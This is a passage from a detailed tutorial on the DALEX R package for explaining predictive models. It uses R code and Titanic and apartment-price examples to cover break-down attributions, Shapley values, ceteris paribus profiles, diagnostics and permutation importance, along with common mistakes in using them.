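# DALEX: an R package for explaining predictive models

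## What DALEX does and how to wrap a model in an explainer

DALEX is a free package for explaining predictive models in R, a programming language for statistics. A predictive model is a function that takes a row of data, such as a ship passenger's age, sex and ticket class, and returns a number, such as the probability that the passenger survived. With a small linear regression, a person can read the reasons for that number from the coefficients. A random forest averages the output of several hundred decision trees, too many to trace a prediction through by hand. Models whose parameters are too numerous or too tangled to interpret are called black boxes. DALEX explains a model by changing its inputs, recording how the predictions change, and returning the result as a table or a plot. This approach is model-agnostic, meaning it needs only the model's predictions, so the same code works for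 a random forest, a neural network or a linear regression.

Przemysław Biecek (2018) introduced DALEX in a five-page paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The name now stands for "moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation". It earlier stood for "Descriptive mAchine Learning EXplanations", which Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) still used in *auditor*, their paper on a sister package for checking a model's errors.

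Biecek gave several reasons for explaining models. A flexible model may fit quirks in how the data were collected, and a subject expert can spot this after seeing how the model behaves. Explanations can help developers find the groups of observations on which a model performs poorly and improve it there. Doctors choosing a therapy need to know which factors drive a recommendation. Explanations also help catch a model whose performance declines quickly after a good start. Explaining a model that predicts well may also teach specialists something new about their subject.

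### Whether to explain black boxes at all

These reasons assume that more accurate models are harder to interpret, a common belief that Biecek adopts. On this view, flexible models usually predict better because they have many parameters, too many for an ordinary person to take in. If this is right, anyone who wants the best predictions has to use a black box and needs tools to examine it.

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. She argues that once such data is properly prepared, logistic regression or a short list of rules often does about as well as a neural network. When her team worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while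 interpreting the models and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. She also reports that three rules using only age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use widely. These examples do not prove that a good simple model always exists. Rudin allows that some high-stakes problem may require a black box, but she had not encountered one.

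Rudin also objects to the explanations themselves. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box redundant, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She mostly has in mind a second model that imitates the original, which can mislead badly. For example, race correlates with age and criminal history, so an imitation could "explain" a risk score by race even if the score never uses race. Most DALEX methods avoid this failure because they query the original model, and changing a column that the model doesn't use leaves the prediction unchanged. But their results are still averages and differences of predictions, which leave out most of what the model does. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions", and the term fits most DALEX output.

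In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) reply to Rudin by distinguishing two cultures in the field. In the first, explanations are meant for patients or bank customers, to justify a decision and earn trust, while in the second they help developers find bugs in a faulty model or learn something from a good one. Biecek and Samek say Rudin's criticism concerns explanations that justify, and they concede that explanations can give lay users unfounded trust. They consider explanations that question a model useful for every model, including supposedly transparent ones, because even ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse. They name DALEX among the existing tools for this work.

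The reply is reasonable but limited. A developer who sees a suspicious curve can go back and test the model, so an incomplete summary does less harm in development than in court. But the reply doesn't address Rudin's claim about accuracy, which she makes most strongly for tabular data, the kind DALEX handles. Someone with a table of data should probably fit a simple model first and see how much a black box improves on it. DALEX is convenient for that comparison because its plots can overlay several models on one scale.

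### One prediction function for every model

R packages have no common way of requesting or returning predictions, so code written to explain a model from one package would break on a model from another. A forest from the `ranger` package returns a list that stores the predicted values in an element named `predictions`. For a boosted model from `gbm`, the caller has to specify how many trees to use and whether to return probabilities. A nearest-neighbour classifier from `caret` returns a matrix with one column per class, and R's built-in logistic regression returns log-odds unless the caller asks for something else.

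DALEX solves this with a single function, `explain()`, which bundles the model with some data and with a prediction function that always takes the same two arguments, a model and new data. The bundle is an *explainer*. (In the 2018 article Biecek also used that word for the explanation methods.) The following code builds one for a random forest on the passenger and crew list of the Titanic, which comes with the package:

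```r
library("DALEX")
library("ranger")

set.seed(1)
rows  <- sample(nrow(titanic_imputed), 1500)
train <- titanic_imputed[rows, ]
test  <- titanic_imputed[-rows, ]

forest <- ranger(factor(survived) ~ gender + age + class + embarked +
                   fare + sibsp + parch,
                 data = train, probability = TRUE)

titanic_exp <- DALEX::explain(forest,
                              data  = test[, -8],
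                              y     = test$survived,
                              label = "Random forest")
```

The index `[, -8]` drops column 8, the target `survived`, from the predictors. The prefix `DALEX::` avoids a clash with the data-handling package `dplyr`, which has its own `explain()`.

According to the package manual, *moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation* (Biecek, 2026), `model` is the only required argument. The defaults for the others are in the source file *R/explain.R*, and some are worth knowing before you rely on them.

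| Argument | What to supply | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | the fitted model | none |
| `data` | the predictors, without the target column | the model's own data, if R can extract it |
| `y` | the true outcomes, one per row of `data` | none; `explain()` prints a warning |
| `predict_function` | a function of the model and new data that returns a number per row | `yhat()`, which covers the common model classes |
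| `residual_function` | a function of the model, data, `y` and prediction function | `y` minus the prediction |
| `label` | a name for plots | the class name of the model |
| `type` | "classification" or "regression" | a guess from the model's class |

The explainer is an ordinary R list. Besides the arguments, it contains `y_hat` (the prediction for each row of `data`), `residuals`, the model's `class`, optional sampling `weights`, and `model_info`, which records the package, its version and the type of task. With three or more outcome classes, the prediction function returns a column for each class, and the default residual is 1 minus the predicted probability of the true class.

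Everything that follows depends on the prediction function. *Simulated data, real problem*, a tutorial from ModelOriented, the group that hosts the package's code, shows this by passing the number 1 as the model. The explainer still works because the prediction function computes x1·x2 + x2 without using its first argument, the model.

Most DALEX explanations repeat one operation on this bundle: alter one or more columns of the data, call the prediction function, and compare or average what comes back. Write *f* for the prediction function and *x*ᵢ for row *i* of *n* rows. Setting variable *j* to the value *z* in every row gives the average prediction

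$$\bar f_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(x_i^{\,j=z}\right),$$

where the superscript marks the one value that has changed. One of Biecek's examples in the manual wraps the function 58 × surface as a toy model of apartment prices. Setting the surface to 50 square metres in every row gives an average of 2,900, and setting it to 60 gives 3,480, so those ten square metres are worth 580 to this model. Changing one variable in a single row, fixing several variables in turn, or shuffling a column and measuring the error again are variations on the same thing.

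### When the true outcomes matter

The operation above doesn't use the true outcomes, `y`. Only explanations that measure error use them, so a missing or wrong `y` affects only those explanations.

| Function | Result | Needs `y` |
|---|---|---|
| `predict_parts()` | attributions for one prediction | no |
| `predict_profile()` | one prediction as a variable changes | no |
| `model_profile()` | average predictions as a variable changes | no |
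| `predict_diagnostics()` | errors on similar observations | yes |
| `model_performance()` | measures of accuracy and error | yes |
| `model_parts()` | importance of variables, as a rise in error | yes |
| `model_diagnostics()` | plots of residuals | yes |

In an example on the help page for `predict_parts()`, Biecek fits a model of `life_length` to an artificial dataset of dragons but mistakenly passes `year_of_birth` to `explain()` as `y`. The attributions are still correct because their calculation doesn't use `y`. Calling `model_parts()` on the same explainer, however, would measure the distance between predicted life lengths and birth years. The help page for `predict_profile()` has the same mistake. `explain()` has no check that could catch it, since the vector is numeric and has the right length. The only clue is the printed residuals, which would be far out of scale.

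### Errors in wrapping, and how they show

`explain()` prints a report as it runs, and most mistakes are visible there. The last line says that a new explainer has been created, even if the prediction function has failed, and the failure appears only as a warning further up (*R/explain.R*). Setting `verbose = FALSE` turns off the report, including these warnings.

Two of the most common errors occur in the project's own tutorial, ModelOriented's *Data for Titanic survival*. The forest there uses seven predictors, but the report lists 8 columns of data because the target, `survived`, is still included. The importance table therefore lists `survived` as a predictor. Shuffling it leaves the loss at 0.2165, the same as for the intact model, because the forest doesn't use that column. Here the error only adds a useless row to the table. If the forest had used `survived` in training, that row would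 have dominated the table, and the model would have been worthless for new passengers.

According to its change log, DALEX added a check for the target among the predictors in version 0.4.7 and removed it in version 1.1. In the source that preceded the July 2026 release, the helper function is still present, but the lines that called it are commented out. Users now have only a note on the help page, so they need to compare the printed column count with the number of predictors themselves.

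The tutorial's other, subtler error is training the forest with `classification = TRUE`, which makes `ranger` return class labels instead of the probabilities it would return with `probability = TRUE`. Every prediction is therefore 0 or 1. The report shows a mean prediction of 0.214 and a mean residual of 0.108, so the true share of survivors is 0.322, and the forest's average is a third too low. A logistic regression on the same page has an average prediction of 0.322, which matches the true share. The labels also change what the plots mean. The forest's age profile reaches 0.56 at age two, which is the share of sampled people whom the forest would label survivors if they were two years old, not their average chance of survival.

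A wrong positive class is harder to notice, because the predictions are valid probabilities of the wrong outcome. For two-class models, DALEX uses the second column of the model's output. R orders factor levels alphabetically by default, so if the outcomes are named "alive" and "dead", the explainer would predict the probability of death, and the effects in its plots would have the opposite sign. On the Titanic data, the mean prediction would be near 0.68. Users can select the right column by passing its name or number to `predict_function_target_column`, an argument added in version 2.1.0.

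Classification packages in R often require the outcome as a factor, R's type for categories, but DALEX needs 0 and 1 for a two-class problem. A factor `y` produces a warning that residuals and losses will not be available. If the factor's levels are "0" and "1", `as.numeric(as.character(y))` converts it correctly; if they are "no" and "yes", `y == "yes"` works. Using `as.numeric(y)` makes things worse because it returns R's internal codes, 1 and 2, so the warning disappears but the mean residual is near 1 instead of 0. With three or more classes, however, `y` must be a factor.

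Leaving out `data` can cause two problems, because `explain()` then tries to extract it from the model. The extracted rows are the training rows, and for a linear regression they also include the target column. The report labels such data "extracted from the model". Using training rows does little harm to explanations built from predictions alone, but it makes measured error too low, especially for a random forest, which nearly memorises its training data. Biecek's 2018 article says the wrapper holds validation data, while the manual describes the same field as the training set. Held-out rows are the better choice, and `update_data()` swaps them into an existing explainer.

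DALEX can also guess the wrong task type. In the Titanic tutorial, it does not recognise the nearest-neighbour classifier and records its task as regression. The default error measure depends on the recorded task, so the tutorial's joint importance chart shows root mean squared error for that model and a ranking-based measure for the other four. Passing `type = "classification"` prevents this.

### Versions and extensions

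Biecek renamed most DALEX functions in version 1.0, so older tutorials use outdated names. He also had the renamed functions call two companion packages, `ingredients` and `iBreakDown`, for the computation. Since version 1.2.0, installing DALEX also installs both packages.

| In the 2018 article | Now |
|---|---|
| `model_performance()` | `model_performance()` |
| `variable_importance()` | `model_parts()` |
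| `variable_response()` | `model_profile()` |
| `prediction_breakdown()` | `predict_parts()` |
| the separate `ceterisParibus` package | `predict_profile()` |

According to DALEX's change log, version 1.3.0 added full support for outcomes with more than two classes. Version 2.5.0 renamed `loss_default()` to `get_loss_default()`, which broke some scripts, and 2.5.1 added kernel SHAP, another attribution method, to `predict_parts()`. Version 2.5.4 reached CRAN, R's central package archive, on 15 July 2026 and was the newest release as of August 2026.

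The built-in `yhat()` covers linear and logistic regression, `glmnet`, `ranger`, `randomForest`, `gbm`, `rpart`, support vector machines from `e1071`, and models from `caret` and `parsnip`, among others. A second package, DALEXtra, covers larger frameworks. Maksymiuk, Biecek and Baniecki describe it in *Extension for 'DALEX' Package* as a set of wrappers. Each wrapper takes nearly the same arguments as `explain()`, supplies the prediction function for its framework, and returns a normal explainer. `explain_tidymodels()` handles tidymodels workflows, which combine data preparation and a model in one object, `explain_mlr3()` handles learners from mlr3, and `explain_h2o()` handles models from the Java library H2O. The wrappers don't solve the problem with factors. In their mlr3 example, Maksymiuk and colleagues train on a factor and still convert it back to 0 and 1 for `y`.

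Models from Python take more work. `explain_scikitlearn()` and `explain_keras()` load a model saved as a pickle file, Python's format for stored objects. The versions of Python and its libraries must match those on the machine that saved the file, and the functions can rebuild that environment from a configuration file. If that machine ran a different operating system, the user may first have to delete the platform-specific build numbers from the configuration file.

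## Explaining a single prediction

DALEX has three functions for examining one prediction: `predict_parts()` shows which variables moved it, `predict_profile()` what would happen if one variable changed, and `predict_diagnostics()` how well the model does on similar observations. Each takes an explainer and one row of data. For the Titanic forest wrapped above, the calls are:

```r
passenger <- test[1, -8]

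predict_parts(titanic_exp, passenger)                      # break-down
predict_parts(titanic_exp, passenger,
              type = "break_down_interactions")
set.seed(1)
predict_parts(titanic_exp, passenger, type = "shap", B = 25)

predict_profile(titanic_exp, passenger, variables = "age")
predict_diagnostics(titanic_exp, passenger, neighbors = 50)
```

### Break-down

The default method of `predict_parts()` is break-down, which splits a prediction among its variables. *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018) proposed the method. DALEX starts with the average prediction over all rows in the explainer. It then replaces one variable in every row with the passenger's value and averages the predictions again. The change in the average is that variable's attribution. DALEX keeps the replaced values and repeats the step with the next variable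 until every row is a copy of the passenger, so the final average equals the passenger's own prediction.

Write $\bar f_S$ for the average prediction after the variables in the set *S* have taken the passenger's values. The attribution of the *j*-th variable in the order is

$$v_j = \bar f_{\{1,\dots,j\}} - \bar f_{\{1,\dots,j-1\}},$$

and the attributions always add up to the difference between the passenger's prediction and the overall average.

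For a linear regression, $v_j$ is the coefficient times the difference between the observation's value and the variable's mean. In the toy model 58 × surface, a 60-square-metre apartment gets an attribution of 58 × (60 − 80) = −1,160 if the mean surface is 80. Staniak and Biecek subtract the mean so that the result doesn't depend on the unit or on where the scale starts. An attribution is therefore relative to the rows in the explainer. A variable can strongly affect the model's predictions and still get an attribution near zero for an observation whose value has an average effect.

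### Why the order matters

If the effect of one variable depends on another, the attributions change with the order of the steps. Biecek and Burzykowski illustrate this in *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a chapter of their book *Explanatory Model Analysis*, with the survival rates of men and boys on the Titanic:

| | Boys (0–16) | Men (17+) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 91.7% (11 of 12) | 7.8% | 13.5% |
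| Other | 31.9% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| All | 40.7% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

The rate for a second-class boy is 91.7%, which is 71.2 percentage points above the overall rate of 20.5%. If class is considered first, it lowers the rate to 13.5%, and age then raises it to 91.7%. If age is considered first, it raises the rate to 40.7%, and class then raises it to 91.7%.

| Order | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Class first | −7.0 | +78.2 |
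| Age first | +51.0 | +20.2 |
| Average of both | +22.0 | +49.2 |

Both orders are arithmetically correct, yet travelling second class counts against the boy in one and strongly for him in the other.

These figures come from selecting the people who match each value, while DALEX overwrites the column for everyone. If a model had learned the four inner cells exactly, DALEX would get 11.8% instead of 13.5% by putting everyone in second class, or 38.1% instead of 40.7% by making everyone a boy, and the reversal for class would remain.

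One remedy is to fix a sensible order. DALEX measures each variable's effect on its own and starts with the largest, so that the main reasons come first on the chart. In the Titanic table, age comes first. This makes the result repeatable, but it still reflects only one of the possible orders. DALEX also ranks the variables separately for each observation, so bars for two passengers may not be comparable unless both calls use the same `order`.

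Another remedy is to show the interaction. The separate effects of class and age give a rate of 20.5 − 7.0 + 20.2 = 33.7%. The actual rate is 91.7%, so the interaction adds 58.0 points. (The book gives 57 because it misprints 91.7 as 90.7.) A single bar for "second-class boy" would show the +71.2 points undivided.

The remaining remedy is to average over all orders, which gives the Shapley values in the last row of the table. With two variables, this splits the interaction equally, so class gets −7.0 + 29.0 and age gets 20.2 + 29.0. The +22.0 for class combines a small negative effect with half of a large interaction, and it differs from the value class gets in either order.

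### Joining variables that interact

With `type = "break_down_interactions"`, DALEX looks for such pairs itself. It measures the effect of each variable alone and of each pair together. The interaction is what remains of the pair's effect after subtracting the two separate ones:

$$\Delta^{I}_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j.$$

DALEX ranks single-variable effects and interactions in one list by absolute size. It then goes down the list and skips any entry that includes a variable it has already used.

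The book's main example is Johnny D, an eight-year-old boy who travelled first class on a fare of 72. A random forest gives him a 0.422 chance of survival, against an average of 0.235 over everyone on board. Age alone has the largest effect, 0.270, and the interaction between fare and class has the next largest. First class alone raises the average prediction by 0.185 and the fare alone by 0.143, but together they raise it by only 0.098, so the interaction is about −0.23. Biecek and Burzykowski explain that 72 is a high fare for the ship but below the median for first class. Together the two values indicate a cheap first-class ticket, so DALEX shows them as one bar.

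| | With interactions | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Age = 8 | +0.269 | +0.252 |
| Fare = 72 and first class | +0.039 | +0.014 and +0.025 |
| Male | −0.083 | −0.094 |
| Embarked at Southampton | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| No siblings or spouse aboard | −0.006 | +0.003 |
| No parents or children aboard | −0.030 | −0.010 |
| Total | +0.187 | +0.187 |

The joint bar doesn't remove the dependence on order. Fare and class add 0.098 when they come first but 0.039 after age. Fare also interacts with age, by −0.164, which is larger in magnitude than the separate effect of gender. That interaction can't appear on the chart because DALEX has already used age.

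Interactions can also differ between observations for the same model. For Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class with a fare of 25, the same forest gives fare and port of embarkation a joint bar, while class has its own.

The search for interactions is slower than ordinary break-down because it covers every pair of variables. With *p* variables, DALEX computes *p*(*p* + 1)/2 average predictions to build the list, which is 28 for the seven Titanic variables and 5,050 for a hundred. Each average requires a prediction for every row. There is no significance test, so chance can determine which pairs appear when the dataset is small. Users can also affect the ranking by raising `interaction_preference`, which makes interactions appear more often, according to the manual of the companion package iBreakDown (*Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions*, by Biecek, Gosiewska and colleagues).

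### Averaging over orders

Lloyd Shapley devised his values in 1953 to divide the gain from a cooperative game among its players. Here the variables are the players and the prediction is the gain. The Shapley value of variable *j* is its break-down attribution averaged over all *p*! orders:

$$\varphi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{J}\left(\bar f_{\pi(J,j)\cup\{j\}} - \bar f_{\pi(J,j)}\right),$$

where *J* is an order and π(*J*, *j*) is the set of variables that come before *j* in it.

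*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another chapter of the book, lists the properties that make this division attractive. Two variables that always have the same effect get the same value, and a variable that never changes the prediction gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

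Seven variables can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so DALEX samples the orders. With `type = "shap"`, it runs break-down over *B* random orders, 25 by default, and averages the attributions. For the 2,207 people in the Titanic data, this requires nearly 390,000 predictions. The standard error of each average shrinks with the square root of *B*, so halving it from its default level requires 100 orders. The `N` argument limits the number of rows to save time.

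The bars in the resulting plot are the averages, and the box plots on them show how each attribution varied between orders. A wide box is a sign of interactions. Adding orders will make the average more precise but won't narrow the box, because the box is not a confidence interval. Johnny D's age contributes positively in all 25 orders and his gender negatively, while fare and class change sign. The Shapley values for fare and class are small because large positive and negative contributions cancel. First class on its own raises the average prediction by 0.185, but someone who saw only the bars might conclude that it hardly mattered.

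Biecek and Burzykowski consider this a basic drawback of the method. Players in a game need to divide a payoff, but someone examining a model wants to know how the variables produce the prediction, and the answer need not be a set of separate shares.

Kernel SHAP, available through `predict_parts_kernel_shap()`, estimates the same Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. It fixes sets of variables at the observation's values, computes the average prediction for each set, and fits the regression to these averages. Sets with very few variables or nearly all of them get the largest weights, and the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. Seven variables form only 128 sets, so an exact answer is feasible. However, the regression gives one number per variable rather than a distribution over orders of variables, so it does not show a change of sign like that of Johnny D's fare.

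### How often additive explanations mislead

Break-down without interactions, Shapley values and LIME all give each variable a separate number. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) tested these methods on a model that is not additive. They trained a random forest on age, sex and class, and explained its prediction of 0.964 for a two-year-old boy in second class. Break-down gave class −0.07 with one ordering of the variables and +0.48 with another, and SHAP gave it +0.24. LIME gave −0.03 for class and −0.16 for age, while every other method gave age a positive value. LIME reports the coefficients of an approximating model, so its numbers need not match the others in size, but the opposite sign for age would mislead almost any reader.

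This is one prediction, picked to make a point. To find out how common the problem is, Gosiewska and Biecek ran the interaction search on 28 classification datasets. They fitted a random forest and three boosted-tree models to each dataset and explained 50 observations per model, 5,600 explanations in all. They report that about 71% contained interactions. Their own tables add up to about half that:

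| Model | Explanations with an interaction |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 51% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 46% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 15% |
| All | 36% |

So the conclusion that most explanations contain interactions holds only for the forests, and barely. Still, a third of all explanations contain interactions, which is a lot, and the search leaves out interactions that rank below the separate effects of their variables.

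The last model's result is odd, because trees of depth 1 use one variable each and their sum should have no interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. But for a truly additive function, overwriting columns would give an interaction of exactly zero whatever the correlations. A more likely cause is that boosted classifiers add up their trees in log-odds, and converting the sum to a probability makes it non-additive. The same happens in logistic regression. Some spread between orders is therefore normal for any classifier explained in probabilities, and a custom prediction function that returns log-odds would show how much of it comes from the conversion.

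### Ceteris paribus profiles

An attribution compares an observation with the average and doesn't reveal what would happen if one of its values changed. `predict_profile()` answers that question with a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") profile. It takes the observation, moves one variable across a range of values, and plots the prediction at each:

$$h_j(z) = f\left(x_*^{\,j=z}\right),$$

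where $x_*$ is the observation.

Biecek uses the function *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂ to show that a model can behave differently near (0, 0) than elsewhere. At (0, 0) the profiles of both variables are flat, because the product stays zero when only one variable changes. But the profile of *x*₁ has slope 2 at (0, 2) and −2 at (0, −2), so a flat profile doesn't mean that the model ignores the variable. According to *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus*, a tutorial from Biecek's group, local and global behaviour are especially likely to differ for observations in sparse regions of the data.

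The same function shows why profiles and attributions can seem to disagree. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are uncorrelated with means of 2 and 3, so the average prediction is 6. At (0, 0) the prediction is 0. Setting either variable to zero in every row lowers the average prediction from 6 to 0, so break-down attributes −6 to whichever variable comes first and 0 to the other. The Shapley values are −3 each, yet both profiles are flat. The zeros explain why the prediction is below average, but changing only one of them would not raise it.

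Biecek suggests using profiles to check constraints, for example that a prediction never falls as a variable rises. Profiles also show how sensitive a prediction is to measurement error. In his apartment example, small changes in the construction year do not change the predicted price, while a larger surface lowers it.

By default, DALEX spaces the values evenly, although Biecek's manual names quantiles as the default in one place. For a skewed variable such as fare, an even grid puts many points in the high price range, where there are few tickets. Setting `variable_splits_type = "quantiles"` puts them where most passengers' fares are. Correlated variables are a harder problem. Biecek and Burzykowski note in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* that adding rooms to an apartment without adding surface area may describe a home that doesn't exist.

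### Errors on similar observations

The methods above explain a prediction whether or not it is accurate. `predict_diagnostics()` finds the observations most similar to the one being explained, 50 by default, and compares their residuals with those of all other rows. It measures similarity by Gower distance, which averages the differences over all variables. For a numeric variable, the difference is divided by the variable's range. For a categorical one, it is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. In *Local-diagnostics Plots*, Biecek and Burzykowski give the example of an apartment whose 25 nearest neighbours have residuals centred on 500, while residuals overall centre on zero. The model underprices apartments of that kind, so its prediction for this one is probably too low.

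DALEX also prints a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For Henry the gap is 0.478 and the p-value is 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The test is a poor guide for yes-or-no outcomes, though, because a group with unusual predictions has unusual residuals even if the model is perfectly calibrated. For example, a passenger with a predicted chance of 0.25 has a residual of either 0.75 or −0.25. The average residual among the neighbours is more informative.

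The Henry example also contains a typical error. The code sets `neighbours = 100`, but the argument is spelled `neighbors`, and R passes the unknown name along without an error or warning. The printed p-value is the value for 50 neighbours. With 100, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

If the call specifies a variable, such as `variables = "age"`, DALEX draws the neighbours' ceteris paribus profiles with their residuals. If the profiles lie close together, small differences between passengers hardly affect the prediction. Parallel profiles suggest that the variable doesn't interact locally with other variables. The profiles of Johnny D's neighbours lie far apart, so his prediction of 0.422 warrants less confidence than its three decimal places suggest.

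### Choosing a method and checking the result

For a table with fewer than about 50 variables, break-down with interactions is a good place to start, because its search takes less computation than evaluating 25 random orders. If no joint bar appears and the Shapley box plots are narrow, all the attribution methods in DALEX will give nearly the same numbers, and ordinary break-down is the quickest. If a joint bar appears, it is better to report the pair together and draw a profile for each of its variables. Shapley values suit comparisons across many observations, because they don't depend on an order chosen separately for each one. Only a profile shows how changing a variable would change the prediction.

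Rerunning Shapley estimates with another seed, and then with *B* = 100, shows whether they have settled. Henry's fare has an average attribution of 0.002 over 25 orders, with individual values from −0.032 to 0.070, so another seed could easily make the average negative. Checking the total doesn't show whether the estimates have settled, because the attributions add up correctly in every order, even with *B* = 1.

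If the averages are stable but a variable's box still crosses zero, the direction of its effect depends on the other variables, and adding more orders won't change that. Turning on interactions may show which variable it interacts with. These checks should come before using iBreakDown's `describe()`, which turns an attribution into a written argument for why a prediction is high or low. Biecek and colleagues modelled the argument's structure on competitive debating. For the second-class boy, `describe()` could present class as raising or lowering the prediction, depending on the order of the variables.

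## Explaining a model across a dataset

DALEX has four main functions for examining a model over many observations. `model_performance()` and `model_diagnostics()` show how large the model's errors are and where they occur, `model_parts()` ranks its variables by importance, and `model_profile()` shows how the average prediction changes with one variable. R-bloggers' *DALEX v 1.0 and the Explanatory Model Analysis* starts with performance and leaves the residuals until last. The apartments data that come with DALEX show why it is better to look at the residuals early.

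```r
library("randomForest")

flats_lm <- lm(m2.price ~ ., data = apartments)
set.seed(1)
flats_rf <- randomForest(m2.price ~ ., data = apartments)

lm_exp <- DALEX::explain(flats_lm, data = apartments_test[, -1],
                         y = apartments_test$m2.price, label = "Linear")
rf_exp <- DALEX::explain(flats_rf, data = apartments_test[, -1],
                         y = apartments_test$m2.price, label = "Forest")

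plot(model_performance(lm_exp), model_performance(rf_exp),
     geom = "histogram")
plot(model_diagnostics(rf_exp), variable = "y", yvariable = "residuals")
plot(model_parts(lm_exp), model_parts(rf_exp))
plot(model_profile(lm_exp, variables = "construction.year"),
     model_profile(rf_exp, variables = "construction.year"))
```

### Two models with the same error

Each row of the artificial data gives an apartment's price per square metre, surface area, number of rooms, floor, district and construction year. Biecek generated the data to imitate Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly identical means, variances and regression lines but very different shapes. Here the comparison is between two models instead of four datasets.

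For a regression, `model_performance()` reports the mean squared error, its square root (RMSE), R² and the median absolute residual. RMSE is in the same units as the outcome:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2}.$$

*Model Performance Measures*, a chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's book, gives an RMSE of 283.09 for the linear regression and 282.95 for the random forest. This 0.05% difference is too small to justify choosing one model over the other, though the chapter concludes that the forest performs better. SmarterPoland.pl's *DALEX Stories* (2018), which covers the same example, calls the two errors on validation data identical.

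The residuals, however, look very different. According to *Apartment-prices*, a set of book-club notes on the example, the linear model's residuals form two clusters, at about −200 and 400, which suggests that the model lacks a yes-or-no variable. Arithmetic supports this. For the residuals to average zero, a third of the apartments must be in the upper cluster. Two clusters at those values would alone give an RMSE of √(⅓ × 400² + ⅔ × 200²) ≈ 283, so the missing variable accounts for nearly all of the model's error.

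The forest's residuals are usually smaller than the linear model's, but a few are very large, and RMSE gives those few a lot of weight because it squares them. The median absolute residual is not affected by them, so it is a useful complement to RMSE. `model_diagnostics()` shows where the large residuals are. In a plot against the true price, the residuals are positive for expensive apartments and negative for cheap ones. DALEX subtracts the prediction from the outcome (the book chapter does the reverse), so the forest's predictions are too low for expensive apartments and too high for cheap ones.

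According to the notes on *Random Forest* residuals, such a pattern may be less of a concern for a forest than for a linear regression. SmarterPoland.pl advises against using this forest at all, because a seller who relies on it would lose money on the best apartments. The second view is more convincing for a pricing model. But part of the slope would appear with any model, because an unusually high price is partly due to luck, which no model can predict. Plotting residuals against predictions, the default, avoids this effect.

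For a two-class problem, `model_performance()` reports accuracy, precision, recall, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUC. In the book's Titanic example, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen victim, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The random forest has an AUC of 0.857 and an accuracy of 0.849, compared with 0.820 and 0.805 for logistic regression. Predicting that everyone died would give an accuracy of 0.68. All of these measures except AUC depend on the classification cutoff, which is 0.5 by default.

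### Ranking variables by shuffling them

`model_parts()` measures permutation importance. It computes the model's loss, shuffles one column so that its values no longer belong to their rows, and computes the loss again. If the model relies on the variable, its predictions get worse. Write $X^{(j,b)}$ for the data after the *b*-th shuffle of column *j*, and $\mathcal L$ for the loss. The importance over *B* shuffles is

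$$I_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathcal L\left(f(X^{(j,b)}),\, y\right) - \mathcal L\left(f(X),\, y\right).$$

The chapter *Variable's Importance* lists these results for a linear regression on the apartments:

| Shuffled column | RMSE | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 281.8 | |
| Construction year | 281.8 | 0.0 |
| Number of rooms | 293.8 | 12.0 |
| Floor | 486.1 | 204.2 |
| Surface | 614.4 | 332.6 |
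| District | 1,018.9 | 737.0 |

In a linear regression, shuffling a numeric column with coefficient β increases the mean squared error on the training rows by 2β²Var(*x*ⱼ) on average. The figure for surface therefore implies that a change of one standard deviation in surface changes the predicted price per square metre by about 386. Unlike the attributions for a single prediction, the increases don't sum to a meaningful total.

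Construction year has no importance here, yet the two clusters of residuals come from it. Permutation importance measures how much the model uses a variable, so a variable that matters a great deal for prices can still get zero if the model does not use it.

The default loss is RMSE for regression, 1 − AUC for classification with two classes, and cross-entropy for three or more. Cross-entropy takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted probability would not change it. If the probabilities themselves matter, cross-entropy or squared error is a better choice.

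Users can also write their own loss function of the outcomes and predictions, but it is easy to get this wrong. An example in Biecek's manual applies the logistic function to the predictions of a logistic regression, although the default prediction function has already converted them to probabilities. This second conversion squeezes every prediction into the range 0.50 to 0.73. Metrics from the package `yardstick` work through `get_loss_yardstick()`, but those for which higher is better, such as accuracy, need `reverse = TRUE`.

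By default, `model_parts()` uses a random sample of 1,000 rows; setting `N = NULL` makes it use all of them. It shuffles each column ten times, and box plots on the bars show how much the loss varied between shuffles. On the Titanic data, averaging ten shuffles instead of using one changed little except the order of the two family-size variables, `sibsp` and `parch`. Such small differences in rank aren't meaningful if the boxes overlap. The underlying function, `feature_importance()` in the companion package `ingredients`, has different defaults. Biecek and Baniecki list them as all rows and RMSE in *Effects and Importances of Model Ingredients*, so calling the function directly on a classifier gives different numbers.

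### Why the bars don't start at zero

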